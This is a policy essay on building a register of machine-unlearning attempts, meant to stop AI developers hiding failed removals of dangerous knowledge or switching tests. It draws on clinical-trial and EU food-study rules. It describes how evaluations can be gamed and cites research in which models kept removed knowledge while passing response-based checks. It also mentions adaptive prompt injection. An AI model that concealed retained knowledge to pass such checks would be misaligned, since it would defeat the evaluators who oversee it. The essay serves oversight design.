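Governments could require some of this through official AI registers. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a register of its most capable models, and that developers be required to register a model before making it publicly available. An entry would include the model's size, the computing power used to train it, a general description of its design and training data, and the security measures that protect it. It would also describe any evaluations the developer had carried out and give their results.

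Under this proposal, a developer that tried to remove dangerous knowledge twenty times and released only the last model would need to register only that model, because the other nineteen would never reach the public. The developer would also register it after seeing its test scores, so the government would learn the results but not which tests the developer had originally planned.

McKernon and colleagues want to keep the burden on developers small, so their proposed register would consist mainly of information developers already have, with no licences or compulsory safety standards. Developers could group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable model on each important measure. This is sensible for a government that wants to know what the most powerful models can do, but it is poorly suited to unlearning. A model that has lost its knowledge of pathogens is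 less capable by design, so the developer might need to keep full information only for the original.

The proposal draws on registers in other industries, including the FDA's registers of food producers, drugs, medical devices and clinical trials. A model register most resembles the ones for drugs and devices, which the government uses to track what is on the market and who is responsible for it. The clinical trial register has a different purpose, because it includes trials of drugs that never reach the market.

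European rules already require developers to document some of the same information. McKernon and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for general-purpose models to include their architecture and number of parameters. Carro and colleagues add that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must run state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant systemic risks and consider independent sources when designing those evaluations. Preregistration would add a dated record of which evaluations a company had planned and what results it expected. Two of Carro's co-authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, and the paper lists the office among the bodies that could adopt a standard based on PREP-Eval.

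McKernon and colleagues would enforce their register with fines based on a developer's annual turnover. They would also require companies that use a powerful model to check that it is registered, which might work even better. Developers would then have a strong reason to register their models, as drug companies do when seeking FDA approval, because customers couldn't use an unregistered one. But checking that a model is on a list is much easier than checking that a list of attempts is complete, because customers know which model they are buying but not how many other versions the developer tried.

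## What would a register of unlearning attempts have to record?

A useful register would list every attempt before it began, include an automatic log of the runs within each attempt, and contain a detailed plan for any attempt whose result the developer meant to rely on. Nobody appears to have published a design for such a register. Its components exist in clinical trial registers, templates for AI experiments and the methods that unlearning researchers describe, but any way of combining them is inference.

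### Runs, attempts and claims

Filling in a form is a small part of the work of a clinical trial, which often takes years, but an unlearning run can take minutes. One search in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* took about 20 hours for 300 runs on a single graphics processor, or about four minutes a run, including the relearning test. With a smaller model, a run took about 18 seconds. If an engineer spent ten minutes on a form for each of the 300 runs, the forms would take 50 hours.

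In many searches, nobody could fill in those forms in advance. Sondej and colleagues used a program that chooses each new group of settings based on the scores so far. A developer using such a program can register the range of settings and the number of runs, but doesn't know the tenth run's settings until the ninth has finished.

Software can record the runs instead. The developer would file one entry for the attempt, and the training system would add a line to a log each time a run started, with the time, the settings and the random seed, and later the scores. If each line included a code computed from the line before, anyone who deleted a line would break the sequence. (The log wouldn't cover runs on a computer outside the system, which is a problem for whoever enforces the rule.)

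Registering only confirmatory attempts would take the least work, but it leaves a large loophole. Suppose the developer in the pathogen example treats its first nineteen attempts as exploration and registers none of them. If the third had passed, it could have repeated that attempt and registered the repeat as confirmatory. Because the developer decides what was exploration after seeing the results, every failure ends up with that label. In her template, Vaccaro asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests, but she accepts that dishonest ones can lie.

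The developer should therefore have to label an attempt exploratory or confirmatory before the first run. An exploratory entry could be a few lines naming the model, the knowledge to be removed and the method, with the log attached. It would need no pass marks, but it couldn't support a certificate. A confirmatory entry would need the full plan. In the example, the regulator would receive nineteen short entries and one long one, and would know how many attempts came before the success.

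Developers could still try to put every attempt in one entry by registering "all known methods, up to 50,000 runs", so a new entry should be compulsory whenever the starting model, the knowledge to be removed or the method changes. The register should also record which model the starting model came from. Otherwise a developer could train a model for one more step, call it a new model and separate it from the failed attempts on the earlier version.

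### What the plan has to fix

WHO lists 24 items that a register must hold before a trial counts as fully registered. According to *WHO ICMJE ClinTrialsgov Cross Ref*, which matches the list to fields on the American register, they include the sample size, the completion date and a summary of the results. Each primary outcome needs a title, a description and a time frame. In unlearning, the closest equivalent to a time frame is the amount of retraining the removal must withstand.

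The list doesn't include a full analysis plan. US rules require sponsors to submit one, according to CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, but *Deborah Zarin Chicago Fall 2017 Meeting Presentation* (Zarin, 2018) lists it among the documents submitted after the trial. An unlearning register should require the plan at the start, because developers have so many choices to make. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that registration without a plan reduced p-hacking.

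**The starting model.** Vaccaro's template asks for the exact version of an open model, identified by a fingerprint of its saved weights. An entry should also give the model's score before unlearning, because a developer could otherwise get an easy pass by "removing" something the model didn't know. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that an unlearning score means little if the original model never learned the information, and one benchmark it examined failed this check.

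A register should record which knowledge an unlearning attempt is meant to remove and which it is meant to keep. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) divide text into material to forget, related material to keep and general material. They used the unlearning method RMU to remove hazardous biology and cyber knowledge from a Llama model, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and about 100-fold on the related text, but not at all on general text from Wikipedia. A plan that tested only general text would have missed the damage to related knowledge, so plans should name tests for both kinds of material to keep.

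**The size of the search.** An entry should set limits on both running time and the number of runs. *Unlearning Under Imbalance* (2026) gave competing methods the same running time and compared the best run of each. That stops a method from winning because it ran longer, but a time limit alone doesn't show how many runs the winner was chosen from. The entry should also give the number of starting models the developer will use. One is enough for a certificate about a single model, but Lanyon and colleagues showed that one can be unrepresentative when the claim is about a method.

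A register would have to record **the rule for choosing the final model**. The rule in *ShadowBench* is a good example because anyone could apply it to the same scores. It rejects any model that still names the target or whose perplexity on ordinary text exceeds 100, then selects the remaining model with the highest perplexity on the target facts. Dorna and colleagues leave open whether researchers may choose a model by the same measure they later report. A register should probably forbid this, since the chosen model's score on that measure will be partly luck. Some researchers already use separate measures to save money. A full evaluation in *Learning What to Forget* cost about $180 in AI grader fees, so the researchers tuned their methods with a cheaper measure and ran the full evaluation only on the final models.

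A register would have to record the plan's rules for stopping each run and for ending the whole search. Sondej and colleagues stopped each run once the model's predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages had moved a fixed distance from the original model's. Without a rule for ending the search, a developer can keep trying runs until one passes, then present that run as the natural end of the work.

A plan should fix the **retraining budget**, including the material, the number of steps and the learning rates, because each can change the result. Sondej and colleagues retrained each model for ten passes through material that didn't overlap with the test questions. They reported the highest score at any point, since an attacker would stop there too.

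### A fictional entry

The entry below is for an invented model, Heron-2. The last column gives the source of each field, but the values are all made up.

| Field | Entry | Basis for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | 0412, filed 11 January | WHO |
| Type | Confirmatory, for a certificate | Vaccaro |
| Starting model | Heron-2, with a fingerprint of its weights; scores 64% on the biology test | Vaccaro; *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* |
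| Knowledge to remove | Ways to make respiratory viruses more dangerous, with a fingerprint of the forget set | Inference |
| Knowledge to keep | Ordinary virology, other biology, general knowledge | Ataee and Triantafillou |
| Method and settings | RMU, with a stated range for each setting | Sondej and colleagues |
| Runs allowed | 60, then four repeats of the chosen settings with new seeds | Inference |
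| Choosing the final model | Reject runs that lose over one point of general knowledge; take the lowest score on 500 practice questions after retraining | Adapted from *ShadowBench* |
| Stopping rule | After 60 runs or on 28 February, whichever is sooner | Inference |
| Primary outcome | 27% or lower on 4,000 sealed biology questions after retraining | WHO for the field; inference for the test |
| Retraining budget | 500 steps at each of three learning rates; the highest score counts | Adapted from Sondej and colleagues |
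| Other required tests | Plain and reworded biology questions; ordinary virology; a loss of at most one point of general knowledge | Inference |
| Open-ended testing | Two outside experts with access to the weights, 80 hours each | Inference |
| Results due | 31 March, whatever they are | WHO for the field; inference for the date |

The register would have to record the number of questions along with the pass mark, because that number determines how much a score varies by chance. If a model guesses on 4,000 four-option questions, its score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A model that has lost the knowledge would therefore almost always score below a pass mark of 27%, while a model with a true accuracy of 30% almost never would.

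The deadline is much shorter than the year US law gives a drug company to report results. An engineer can test a finished model in days, and a developer might release it within weeks, so results that arrived a year later would be of little use to the regulator.

### Spotting a dropped attempt or a switched test

Suppose that on 2 April the developer announces that Heron-2 has lost its dangerous knowledge, citing a score of 25.8% on a biology test. A reader searches the register for the starting model's fingerprint and finds three entries, including two that the announcement doesn't mention. Number 0398 is an exploratory attempt that failed. Number 0405 is a confirmatory attempt that has no results, although they were due on 28 February.

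The missing results don't prove that attempt 0405 failed, since the developer may have cancelled it before the first run. But a reader can ask for the log, which should show what happened. Readers can also check for missing runs within an attempt. If the log for attempt 0412 numbers its runs from 1 to 60 and the results cover 58 of them, the developer has to account for the other two. Some runs crash, so the log should record how each one ended.

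To check for a switched test, the reader compares the announcement with the plan. The registered primary outcome was the score after retraining, but the announced 25.8% is the score on the plain questions. The score after retraining was 41%, well above the pass mark. The developer reported a real result from a registered test, but not from the test that was supposed to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

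The developer might have edited the entry to make the plain questions its primary outcome. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps its old entries, and Zarin describes how readers can see the original outcome measures listed alongside the current ones. The site added a history tab in December 2022 that makes changes easier to see, according to its *What's New* page. If the log contains the first retraining score on 12 March and the Heron-2 entry changed on 20 March, the edit came too late to count.

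### The case against a fixed plan

Attackers change their approach when it fails, so good testers must too, and a plan written months in advance can't anticipate everything they will try. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) gives an example from another area of AI security, protecting AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Several defences that did very well against a fixed set of attacks let through up to half of the attacks once the attacker could adapt.

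Registration could make matters worse by committing a developer to a poor test or by giving it a known target to train towards. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, provide evidence of both dangers. They taught small language models invented facts, then tried to remove some of them, producing 820 treated models. They also trained comparison models without the facts to be removed, so they knew roughly what a successful removal should look like.

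To pass, a treated model had to show no clear sign of the removed facts and stay within fixed limits on other damage. Only 3 of the 820 passed. The comparison models, which had nothing to forget, passed in only 1 of 45 cases, so the limits were too strict for these models. A regulator that had written those limits into law would have rejected nearly every removal, including perfect ones.

Yang and Yeung had decided before the check what each outcome would mean, and this outcome meant dropping the limits. They then wrote new limits based on the comparison models' performance, again before running the analysis, and 38 of the 820 passed. That count depends heavily on a judgement about how much variation to allow. When they applied the strictest allowance to every family of models, only four passed.

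A planned test can also be incapable of failing anyone. To look for leftover knowledge, Yang and Yeung ranked each treated model's errors on removed facts against its errors on facts that it had never learned. With $m$ removed facts and $n$ never-learned ones, the smallest p-value this test can produce is $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. If the developer has $K$ candidate models and wants to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the test can reject a model only when

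$$\binom{m+n}{m}\ge\frac{K}{0.05}$$

For 20 candidates, the right-hand side is 400. Four facts of each kind give only 70 on the left, so the test could not reject any model, however much it remembered. With sixteen never-learned facts, the left-hand side rises to 4,845, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 models. A developer acting in good faith could easily register the version that cannot reject any model. Adding candidates can also make a working test unable to reject any model, which is another reason to fix their number in advance.

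Whoever accepts a plan should therefore first try its tests on models already known to have or lack the knowledge. The untreated model should fail, and a model that never learned the subject should pass. For biology, one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* might serve as the second model. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to go further and require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and to have outside experts review them. One such assumption is that a model that can't do a simple test task can't do the dangerous task it stands for. Writing this down gives the reviewer a specific claim to challenge, though it doesn't make a weak test stronger.

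Many unlearning methods work by making the model worse at particular sentences. Yang and Yeung found that such methods mostly suppressed the wording used in training. Depending on the method, 77% to 87% of the resulting models still showed signs of the removed facts when the wording changed. A developer that knew the exact test questions could easily exploit this by training on their wording.

### Combining fixed and open-ended tests

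A regulator could require every developer to run a minimum set of tests and report all the scores, while leaving testers free to devise others. This would prevent a developer from dropping the relearning test after a bad result and let outsiders compare attempts. The set would go out of date as attackers found new methods, so the regulator would have to revise it regularly and apply the version in force when the developer filed its plan.

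Beyond the minimum, the plan could fix how much effort testers put in and let them choose the attacks. In the Heron-2 entry, two experts get 80 hours each and access to the weights. They would report every line of attack they tried, including those that failed. For studies with many possible versions, Vaccaro similarly suggests registering the whole range along with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the worst case.

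Open-ended testing should be able to overturn a pass but never a failure. Otherwise a developer whose model failed the relearning test could point to 160 hours in which experts found no successful attack. The more attacks the experts try, the more likely one is to appear to succeed by luck, so they should repeat a successful attack on new questions before it overturns a pass.

It also matters who does this testing. Sondej and colleagues designed an attack that exploited their knowledge of how their method works, and it recovered no more than ordinary retraining did. That is encouraging, and more than many researchers attempt, but the people who invented a defence are not the most likely to find its weakness. A developer's own staff would have the same difficulty, and they would also have a financial interest in the result.

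Sealed questions reduce the risk that a developer tailors training to the test. An independent evaluator would write them, keep them private and run the final test. Yang and Yeung kept a set of question templates out of all training and selection, then used it once. Their check for leftover knowledge rejected the models that still knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the comparison models in 44.

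New questions don't expose every kind of concealment, however. Yang and Yeung also built models that kept the knowledge but had a penalty that made the correct answers less likely to appear. In 12 of the 45 cases, these models passed every check based on reading their responses. Yang and Yeung point out that retraining would catch them, because such a model "relearns instantly". The minimum set should therefore include a relearning test even when the questions are secret.

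Developers will need to change some plans. One of the six students who tried the protocol in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* used its field for adjustments to add a scoring detail they had forgotten. An unlearning register could allow any amendment before the first result on the final tests, as long as the developer dated it and gave a reason. After that, the developer could add tests but would still have to report the original ones, and the added tests could not change a failure into a pass.

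For an ordinary test, nobody outside the company can tell when an engineer first saw a score. If an independent evaluator holds the questions and keeps them secret, it also knows when it released the results, so it can confirm that an amendment was filed before then.

These measures answer most of the objection, but they make the result less certain. A pass would mean that the model had met a fixed standard and that capable people had failed to break it in a stated number of hours. A determined attacker might spend a hundred times as long. The measures have also not been tried together, so nobody knows how often 160 hours would be enough to find a serious weakness.

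A regulator should also be able to leave a result undecided. Yang and Yeung's procedure returned "uncertified" in 30 of 45 cases because no candidate met the revised limits. It also returns "uncertified" when the test can't distinguish a good removal from a bad one, as happened on TOFU. Developers would dislike an undecided result, but forcing a pass or fail would make the evidence look better than it was.

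### Trade secrets and dangerous topics

A complete entry would contain information a developer has good reason to keep private. The settings may be trade secrets. Publishing the list of knowledge to remove could do much more harm, since it would tell a would-be attacker which topics experts consider most dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of public reports and give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, whose statement then appears in the report. Barnett and Thiergart similarly want developers to publish their assumptions only where that would be safe.

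A fully public register would be the easiest to check, because any rival, journalist or researcher could look for missing results. It would also reveal the most information, so some developers would describe the knowledge too vaguely for anyone to tell what they had promised to remove.

A regulator could instead hold the entries in confidence. It would see everything it needed, but everyone else would have to trust it to read the entries and act on them. This has already been a problem in medicine, where the FDA knew about the failed vilazodone trials but doctors who relied on journals did not. A confidential register would also be an attractive target for thieves, since it would hold many companies' secrets in one place.

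The remaining option is to keep the plan sealed but publish its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing the pass mark from 27% to 28% would give a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash or write a different file that matches it. The developer publishes the hash when it files the plan and releases the plan with the results. Anyone can then compute the plan's hash and check that it matches the published one.

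The developer should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Without one, a rival that had guessed everything in the file except the pass mark could try each likely value until the result matched the developer's hash.

A fingerprint proves that a plan existed on a certain date and hasn't changed since, but a developer could still cheat by sealing several plans. It might file one plan with plain questions as the primary outcome and another with the relearning test, then open the one that gave the better result. It could also keep a plan sealed if the attempt failed. So each attempt needs a single numbered entry, a date by which the developer must open the plan, and someone who holds a copy in case the developer refuses.

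The best arrangement is probably to publish part of each entry and seal the rest. For Heron-2, the public would see the entry's number and date, the developer's name, the type of attempt, the number of runs allowed, the results deadline and the fingerprint of the plan. The regulator would hold the plan itself. The forget set could stay with the developer, with only its fingerprint in the plan, so that a break-in at the regulator wouldn't expose it. When the results came in, the regulator would publish the outcome of each required test and confirm that the tests matched the sealed plan.

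Even the public part of the register would reveal something to competitors. Fifteen entries for one model would suggest that the developer was struggling, and perhaps that it was close to a release. The regulator could delay publishing the public part for a few months, as long as each entry showed the date it was filed. It should publish the whole list for a model before anyone relies on a certificate for that model, because readers need to know the number of attempts to judge the one that passed.

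### Cost, and the risk of fewer attempts

The log should add little work, since researchers such as Sondej and colleagues already keep one, but the plan takes more. Carro and colleagues accept that their protocol can use more resources than the alternatives, and say it doesn't suit very short timelines or purely exploratory work. They expect to save some of those resources by running fewer badly designed evaluations. Vaccaro adds that people who stick to a plan may have to report an analysis they now recognise as poor.

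Testing would probably cost more than the paperwork. *Learning What to Forget* reports a cost of $180 for a full evaluation, so evaluating twenty final models would cost $3,600, which is little for a large company. Expert testers and thousands of new questions would cost far more, although developers could share the expense of writing the questions. A plan could also save money by letting the developer record a failure if the final model clearly fails the plain questions, without paying two experts to attack it for 160 hours.

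A more serious worry is that developers will attempt fewer removals. The duty would apply only to those that try, so a company that left dangerous knowledge in its model would have nothing to register or publish. Drug companies can't avoid trials this way because they need them to get a drug approved, but a developer can often release a model without any unlearning. Some developers might switch to filtering the training data, which a register of unlearning attempts wouldn't cover.

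There is no evidence on how large this effect would be, but several design choices would make it smaller. Exploratory entries take little effort, and the regulator could promise not to penalise a developer for an honest failure. It could also require the same tests of dangerous knowledge on every powerful model, whether or not the developer had tried to remove any, so that doing nothing would no longer look better than trying and failing.

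The weaker form of the proposal would deter fewer developers, because they would take on the duty only in return for a certificate. It could still cover failed attempts if the regulator certified a model only when the developer had a complete log of earlier attempts on it. Developers that hoped to apply would then have to log every attempt from the first, before they knew whether any would succeed.

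## How would an unregistered attempt come to light?

An unregistered attempt usually wouldn't come to light unless someone who worked on it spoke up. A single engineer can run one on the company's own computers and delete the result the same day, whereas a drug company can't run a trial without involving many outsiders, some of whom keep records.

### Who knows about a clinical trial

Before a clinical trial starts, an ethics committee reads the plan and decides whether to approve it. In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug in people generally also has to file an application with the FDA, then wait 30 days in case the agency objects. The trial needs hospitals, doctors and pharmacists, and patients sign consent forms. To deny that the trial happened, a company would have to keep all of them quiet.

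The FDA asks about trials again when a company applies to sell a drug, which is how it knew about the five failed vilazodone trials. Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for those trials.

These witnesses don't know about every trial or result. A trial that takes place entirely abroad may not need an FDA filing beforehand. People who know that a trial happened may not learn its results for years, as with lorcainide.

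### Rehearsing in private

An unlearning run needs no patients, hospital or official permission, and it uses very little computing compared with the original training. The computing needed to train a model grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text it processes. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens and an unlearning run uses 10 million, the run takes about a millionth as much computing. A thousand such runs would add only 0.1% to the computing used for the original training.

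A developer that wanted to cheat would therefore probably rehearse on computers that the register's log doesn't cover. It would copy the model there, try methods until one passed, then register a new attempt with the same settings and repeat the run. Nothing in the register would look wrong, since the plan would predate the registered run, the log would have no gaps and the results would arrive on time. The regulator would see one successful attempt, even if the developer had already failed nineteen times in private.

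Drug companies also run preliminary trials, but the FDA can see them. A company often uses a Phase 2 trial to help choose the dose and primary outcome for its larger Phase 3 trials, and it has to report both phases. A secret preliminary trial would need its own patients and ethics committee, and it could take years.

### The European rule on food studies

The rule closest to a register of unlearning attempts is in European food law. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the safety of products such as pesticides, additives and genetically modified crops, largely from studies that manufacturers pay for. A manufacturer could commission three toxicity studies and submit only the two with favorable results. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* examines real cases of undisclosed studies.

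Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA in advance of every study they commission or carry out to support an application. The duty is in Article 32b of the EU's General Food Law (Regulation 178/2002), added by Regulation 2019/1381. The company must give the study's title and scope, the laboratory, the start date and the planned completion date. A laboratory in the EU must separately notify EFSA of the same study and name the company that commissioned it.

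Suppose a company commissions three studies from a laboratory in Lyon, and one finds liver damage. If the company leaves that study out of its application, EFSA still has the laboratory's notification and can ask for the results. Both the company and the laboratory would have to break the law to keep the study secret from the start.

*Update on Notification of New Studies Process* (Puiu, 2020) describes how EFSA planned to match the two notifications. When a company notified a study, the system would alert the laboratory, which would have 30 days to confirm it. If the laboratory notified first, the system would alert the company instead. The system would also record every change.

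The penalties fall on the application:

- If an application relies on a study that nobody notified, it is invalid. The company can notify the study late and resubmit, but the check of the new application starts only six months after that notification.
- If an application leaves out a study that the company or the laboratory did notify, it is also invalid. The company has to submit all the notified studies, then wait six months.
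- If EFSA notices a missing study only during its safety assessment, it suspends its own deadline until six months after it receives the data.

A company can avoid these consequences if it has a valid justification. It also needs a justification to withdraw a study from the database, according to EFSA's *The novel food application process* (2025). Otherwise, a company could notify every study and withdraw the ones that went badly.

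The six-month wait is a good penalty because it follows from the application itself, so nobody has to decide whether to prosecute. The FDA, by contrast, has to pursue each overdue trial separately and lists no fines.

### Gaps in the food rule

The cross-check depends on a second party, which a company that owns its laboratory doesn't have. Puiu's flow chart appears to skip the alert when a company uses an internal testing facility. This is the most important gap for unlearning, because a developer can do all the work itself.

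Laboratories outside the EU have to notify EFSA of a study only if an agreement with their country requires it. A company that commissions a study abroad is still legally required to notify EFSA, but if it doesn't, EFSA may have no notification from the laboratory to reveal the omission.

Notifications also don't have to include an analysis plan or a primary outcome, so they can reveal that a study went unreported but not whether its primary outcome was changed. EFSA publishes them only after it has received an application and decided which parts of the accompanying studies to disclose. If a product fails its safety tests and the company never applies, the public may never hear about the failure.

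The starting date can also be unclear. The law says companies must notify a study "without delay", which EFSA interprets as before the study starts. In feedback published by EFSA (2024), German officials complained that they and many applicants didn't know whether to count from the day the study director signed the plan, the day someone audited it, or the day the experiment began. An unlearning attempt has no obvious beginning either, although software can record the exact second a run starts. A regulator would have to say whether the attempt begins when an engineer writes the code, tries it on a small model, or first runs it on the model in question.

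The rule also doesn't cover studies that began before March 2021, a gap that matters less for AI. Companies generally don't repeat old studies when they renew a pesticide's approval. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* counts 318 approved active substances, excluding a few special categories. Only four of the 318 were first approved in the previous five years, so the evidence on most pesticides will come mainly from older studies for many years. Developers replace their AI models much faster, so an unlearning register would soon cover most of the models in use.

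### Have companies complied since 2021?

Companies and laboratories notified 26,473 studies to the database between March 2021 and November 2024 (EFSA, 2024). But nobody knows how many they should have notified, so the total can't show how many they hid.

EFSA's figures on applications don't settle the question either. They show that 182 of 286 pesticide applications and 602 of 791 other applications were valid, but EFSA doesn't say how many of the rest it had rejected, how many it was still checking, or why.

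The evidence is better for novel foods, which are foods that people in the EU did not eat to a significant degree before May 1997. In *The novel food evaluation process delays access to food innovation*, Le Bloch, Rouault and colleagues (2025) examined 292 applications and found that EFSA had rejected 30 for breaking Article 32b. Companies had submitted 13 of the 30 in 2021, 10 in 2022 and 7 in 2023. Total applications also fell, so the share that EFSA rejected stayed between 21% and 26% a year. Each rejection took 297 days on average.

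Almagro and Gosálbez (2023), in *Novel Foods*, give a much higher figure: EFSA had terminated more than half of the new applications submitted since 2021. Le Bloch and colleagues counted differently, leaving out applications that companies had withdrawn or that EFSA's website listed as terminated. Their total for 2021 also includes some applications from before the rule took effect. Both groups work for food industry consultancies.

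Most of these companies don't seem to have been hiding anything. Almagro and Gosálbez blame confusion over which studies counted. Nearly 60% of terminations involved missing or late notifications of stability studies, which test how a product changes over time. More than 60% involved analyses of a product's composition or its physical and chemical properties, and an application could have both problems. In 2023 EFSA clarified that companies had to notify stability studies but not the other analyses. *Update from FDP Unit on post-TR GMO dossiers* (Parisi and Van Haver, 2024) lists the same exemptions, along with studies that only validate a test method.

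These rejections show that EFSA enforces the rule, sometimes harshly, but they aren't evidence that the cross-check finds hidden studies. When a company relies on an unnotified study, the study is in its application, where EFSA can see it. An unlearning regulator would most like to know how often a laboratory's notification has exposed a study that the company left out, and the published figures don't include that.

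The EU will extend the idea to chemicals from 2 November 2027. Under a November 2025 regulation, also on EUR-Lex, companies and laboratories will each have to notify the European Chemicals Agency of safety studies, including those companies carry out themselves. A company will also have to tell the laboratory that a study is subject to the rule, which should prevent some of the confusion seen with food.

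Breaking the chemicals rule won't invalidate an application. Approval procedures for chemicals vary widely, and lawmakers thought changing them would go beyond the regulation's purpose. Each member state will set its own penalties instead. These may well be weaker than EFSA's approach, because a national authority will have to discover the breach and then choose to act.

### Replacing the witnesses

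A regulator could support an unlearning register in several ways, and each would leave some evasions undetected.

| Support | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing certificates to unregistered work | A developer that openly relies on an unregistered attempt | Private rehearsals; developers that don't want a certificate |
| Compulsory run logs | Runs that someone deletes or relabels after seeing the scores | Runs on computers outside the logging system |
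| Inspection of stored models | An unlisted model that is still in storage | Models that the developer has deleted or keeps elsewhere |
| Outside evaluators who notify separately | Failed outside tests, and switching between evaluators | Tests by the developer's own staff |
| Signed statements | Careless omissions, if the signatory checks | A lie that nobody can disprove |
| Protection for staff who report | Rehearsals that worry someone on the team | Rehearsals by people who stay silent |

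Refusing certificates is the simplest of these, and the food rule suggests that companies take notice of it. The regulator should publish clear definitions first, or it will spend its first two years rejecting honest developers. It may also want a penalty shorter than six months, since a developer could have replaced the model by then.

An inspector could check a logged run by repeating it with the same starting model, settings and random seed, then seeing whether the new run produced nearly the same model. The two models might not match exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a slightly different order each time. Unlearning runs take little enough computing that an inspector could repeat a random sample of them. This would be a good way to find false entries, but it would not reveal runs that the developer never logged.

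To look for attempts missing from the developer's logs, the inspector could compare the computing time the developer used with the time the logs account for. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) suggests a similar comparison for the largest training runs. Before training began, a company would tell the public or its government when the run would start and end, how much computing power and data the run would use, and how capable the company expected the model to be. These figures should be consistent, because a model's capability depends fairly predictably on the computing power and data used to train it. If they weren't, the government could ask why.

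Belfield's method suits very large runs, which are hard to hide. Satellite images can sometimes show how a data centre gets its power. An unlearning search can be far too small to notice. The 300-run search in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* used one graphics processor for about 20 hours. A cluster of 10,000 processors provides 240,000 processor-hours a day, so that search would use less than 0.01% of one day's capacity. Larger models need more computing, but a private search could still easily go unnoticed among ordinary experiments. There seems to be no tested way to prove that a log of unlearning runs is complete.

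Belfield argues that the paperwork would cost only a small fraction of the price of a major training run, and that companies already have the information. For an unlearning run, the paperwork would cost a small fraction of the run's price only if software kept the logs.

Inspectors could also search a developer's storage for models that don't appear in the log. A model that has been through unlearning usually has weights very close to those of its starting model, so inspectors could often tell where it came from. The developer would have to keep its models long enough for someone to look. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so keeping the results of 300 runs would take 600 terabytes. Keeping only the final model from each of twenty attempts would be much more reasonable, at 40 terabytes. But every extra copy increases the risk of theft,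 and copies from failed attempts would still contain the dangerous knowledge.

Food regulators already inspect some of the studies behind applications. According to EFSA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025), its latest audit programme covered 18 studies, and every completed audit confirmed that the laboratory had followed the required standards. The European Commission also sends experts to check laboratories. These inspections mainly check the quality of known studies, and 18 is a small sample, so they are weak evidence that inspectors would find an unlisted study.

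Outside evaluators could notify the regulator of tests, as laboratories do under the food rule. If a model failed one evaluator's test and the developer hired another evaluator, the regulator would receive notifications from both. To avoid the problem of foreign laboratories, the regulator could accept results only from evaluators that had agreed to notify it, wherever they were based. It should give them only a day or two to confirm a test, because a developer could finish a whole attempt in the 30 days that EFSA allows. Belfield also proposes that companies say before training which outside bodies they have hired and how many weeks those bodies will have, so that people can check afterwards whether the companies did what they said.

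A signed statement would work like the certification that drug companies give the FDA. A named executive would declare that the register listed every attempt on the model and its earlier versions, including attempts by subsidiaries and contractors. This wouldn't stop a determined liar, but an executive who faced a personal penalty would probably check with the engineers before signing. The statement would also remove the excuse that a rehearsal was only informal testing.

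An unregistered attempt could come to light through staff, who are the closest equivalent to the witnesses in a clinical trial. An engineer who ran the private search knows about it, and colleagues who saw the scores might too. Legal protection would help only if it covered this kind of report, because a rehearsal may not break any safety law and a confidentiality agreement might forbid the engineer from mentioning it. The regulator would therefore need to make an unregistered attempt a breach in itself and let staff report it directly. Even then, one engineer can start an automatic search of several hundred runs without anyone else finding out.

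The register might also provide a clue. Unlearning is difficult, so a regulator would have reason to suspect unregistered rehearsals if a developer's registered attempts nearly always succeeded and it had logged hardly any exploratory work. This would justify an inspection but not a penalty, because the developer might just be very good at unlearning.

### When a private rehearsal does no harm

A developer could admit to rehearsing but argue that its private failures don't matter, because the registered repetition is a new test. This is a good defence of a narrow claim about one model. In the earlier worked example, a failed removal has the same 8% chance of passing a fresh test whether the developer produced the model on the first attempt or the twentieth.

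The defence holds only if an independent evaluator puts secret questions to the exact model that the developer will release, and the regulator counts the developer's submissions. Even then, the developer can practise for the rest of the test. Suppose the plan says that the evaluator will retrain the model for 500 steps. The developer can privately try methods until it finds one that withstands 500 steps, even if that method fails at 600. The registered score would be accurate, but an attacker has no reason to stop at 500. To address this, the evaluator could choose the number of steps from a wide range after the developer has handed over the model. Practising for the test would then mean finding a method that withstands the whole range, which is what the regulator wants.

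Even a fair final test can't show how often the developer's method fails, which matters to companies that want to use the method and to a regulator deciding how far to trust a pass. The regulator therefore still has a reason to ask for the full list of attempts, even if it expects some developers to omit some.
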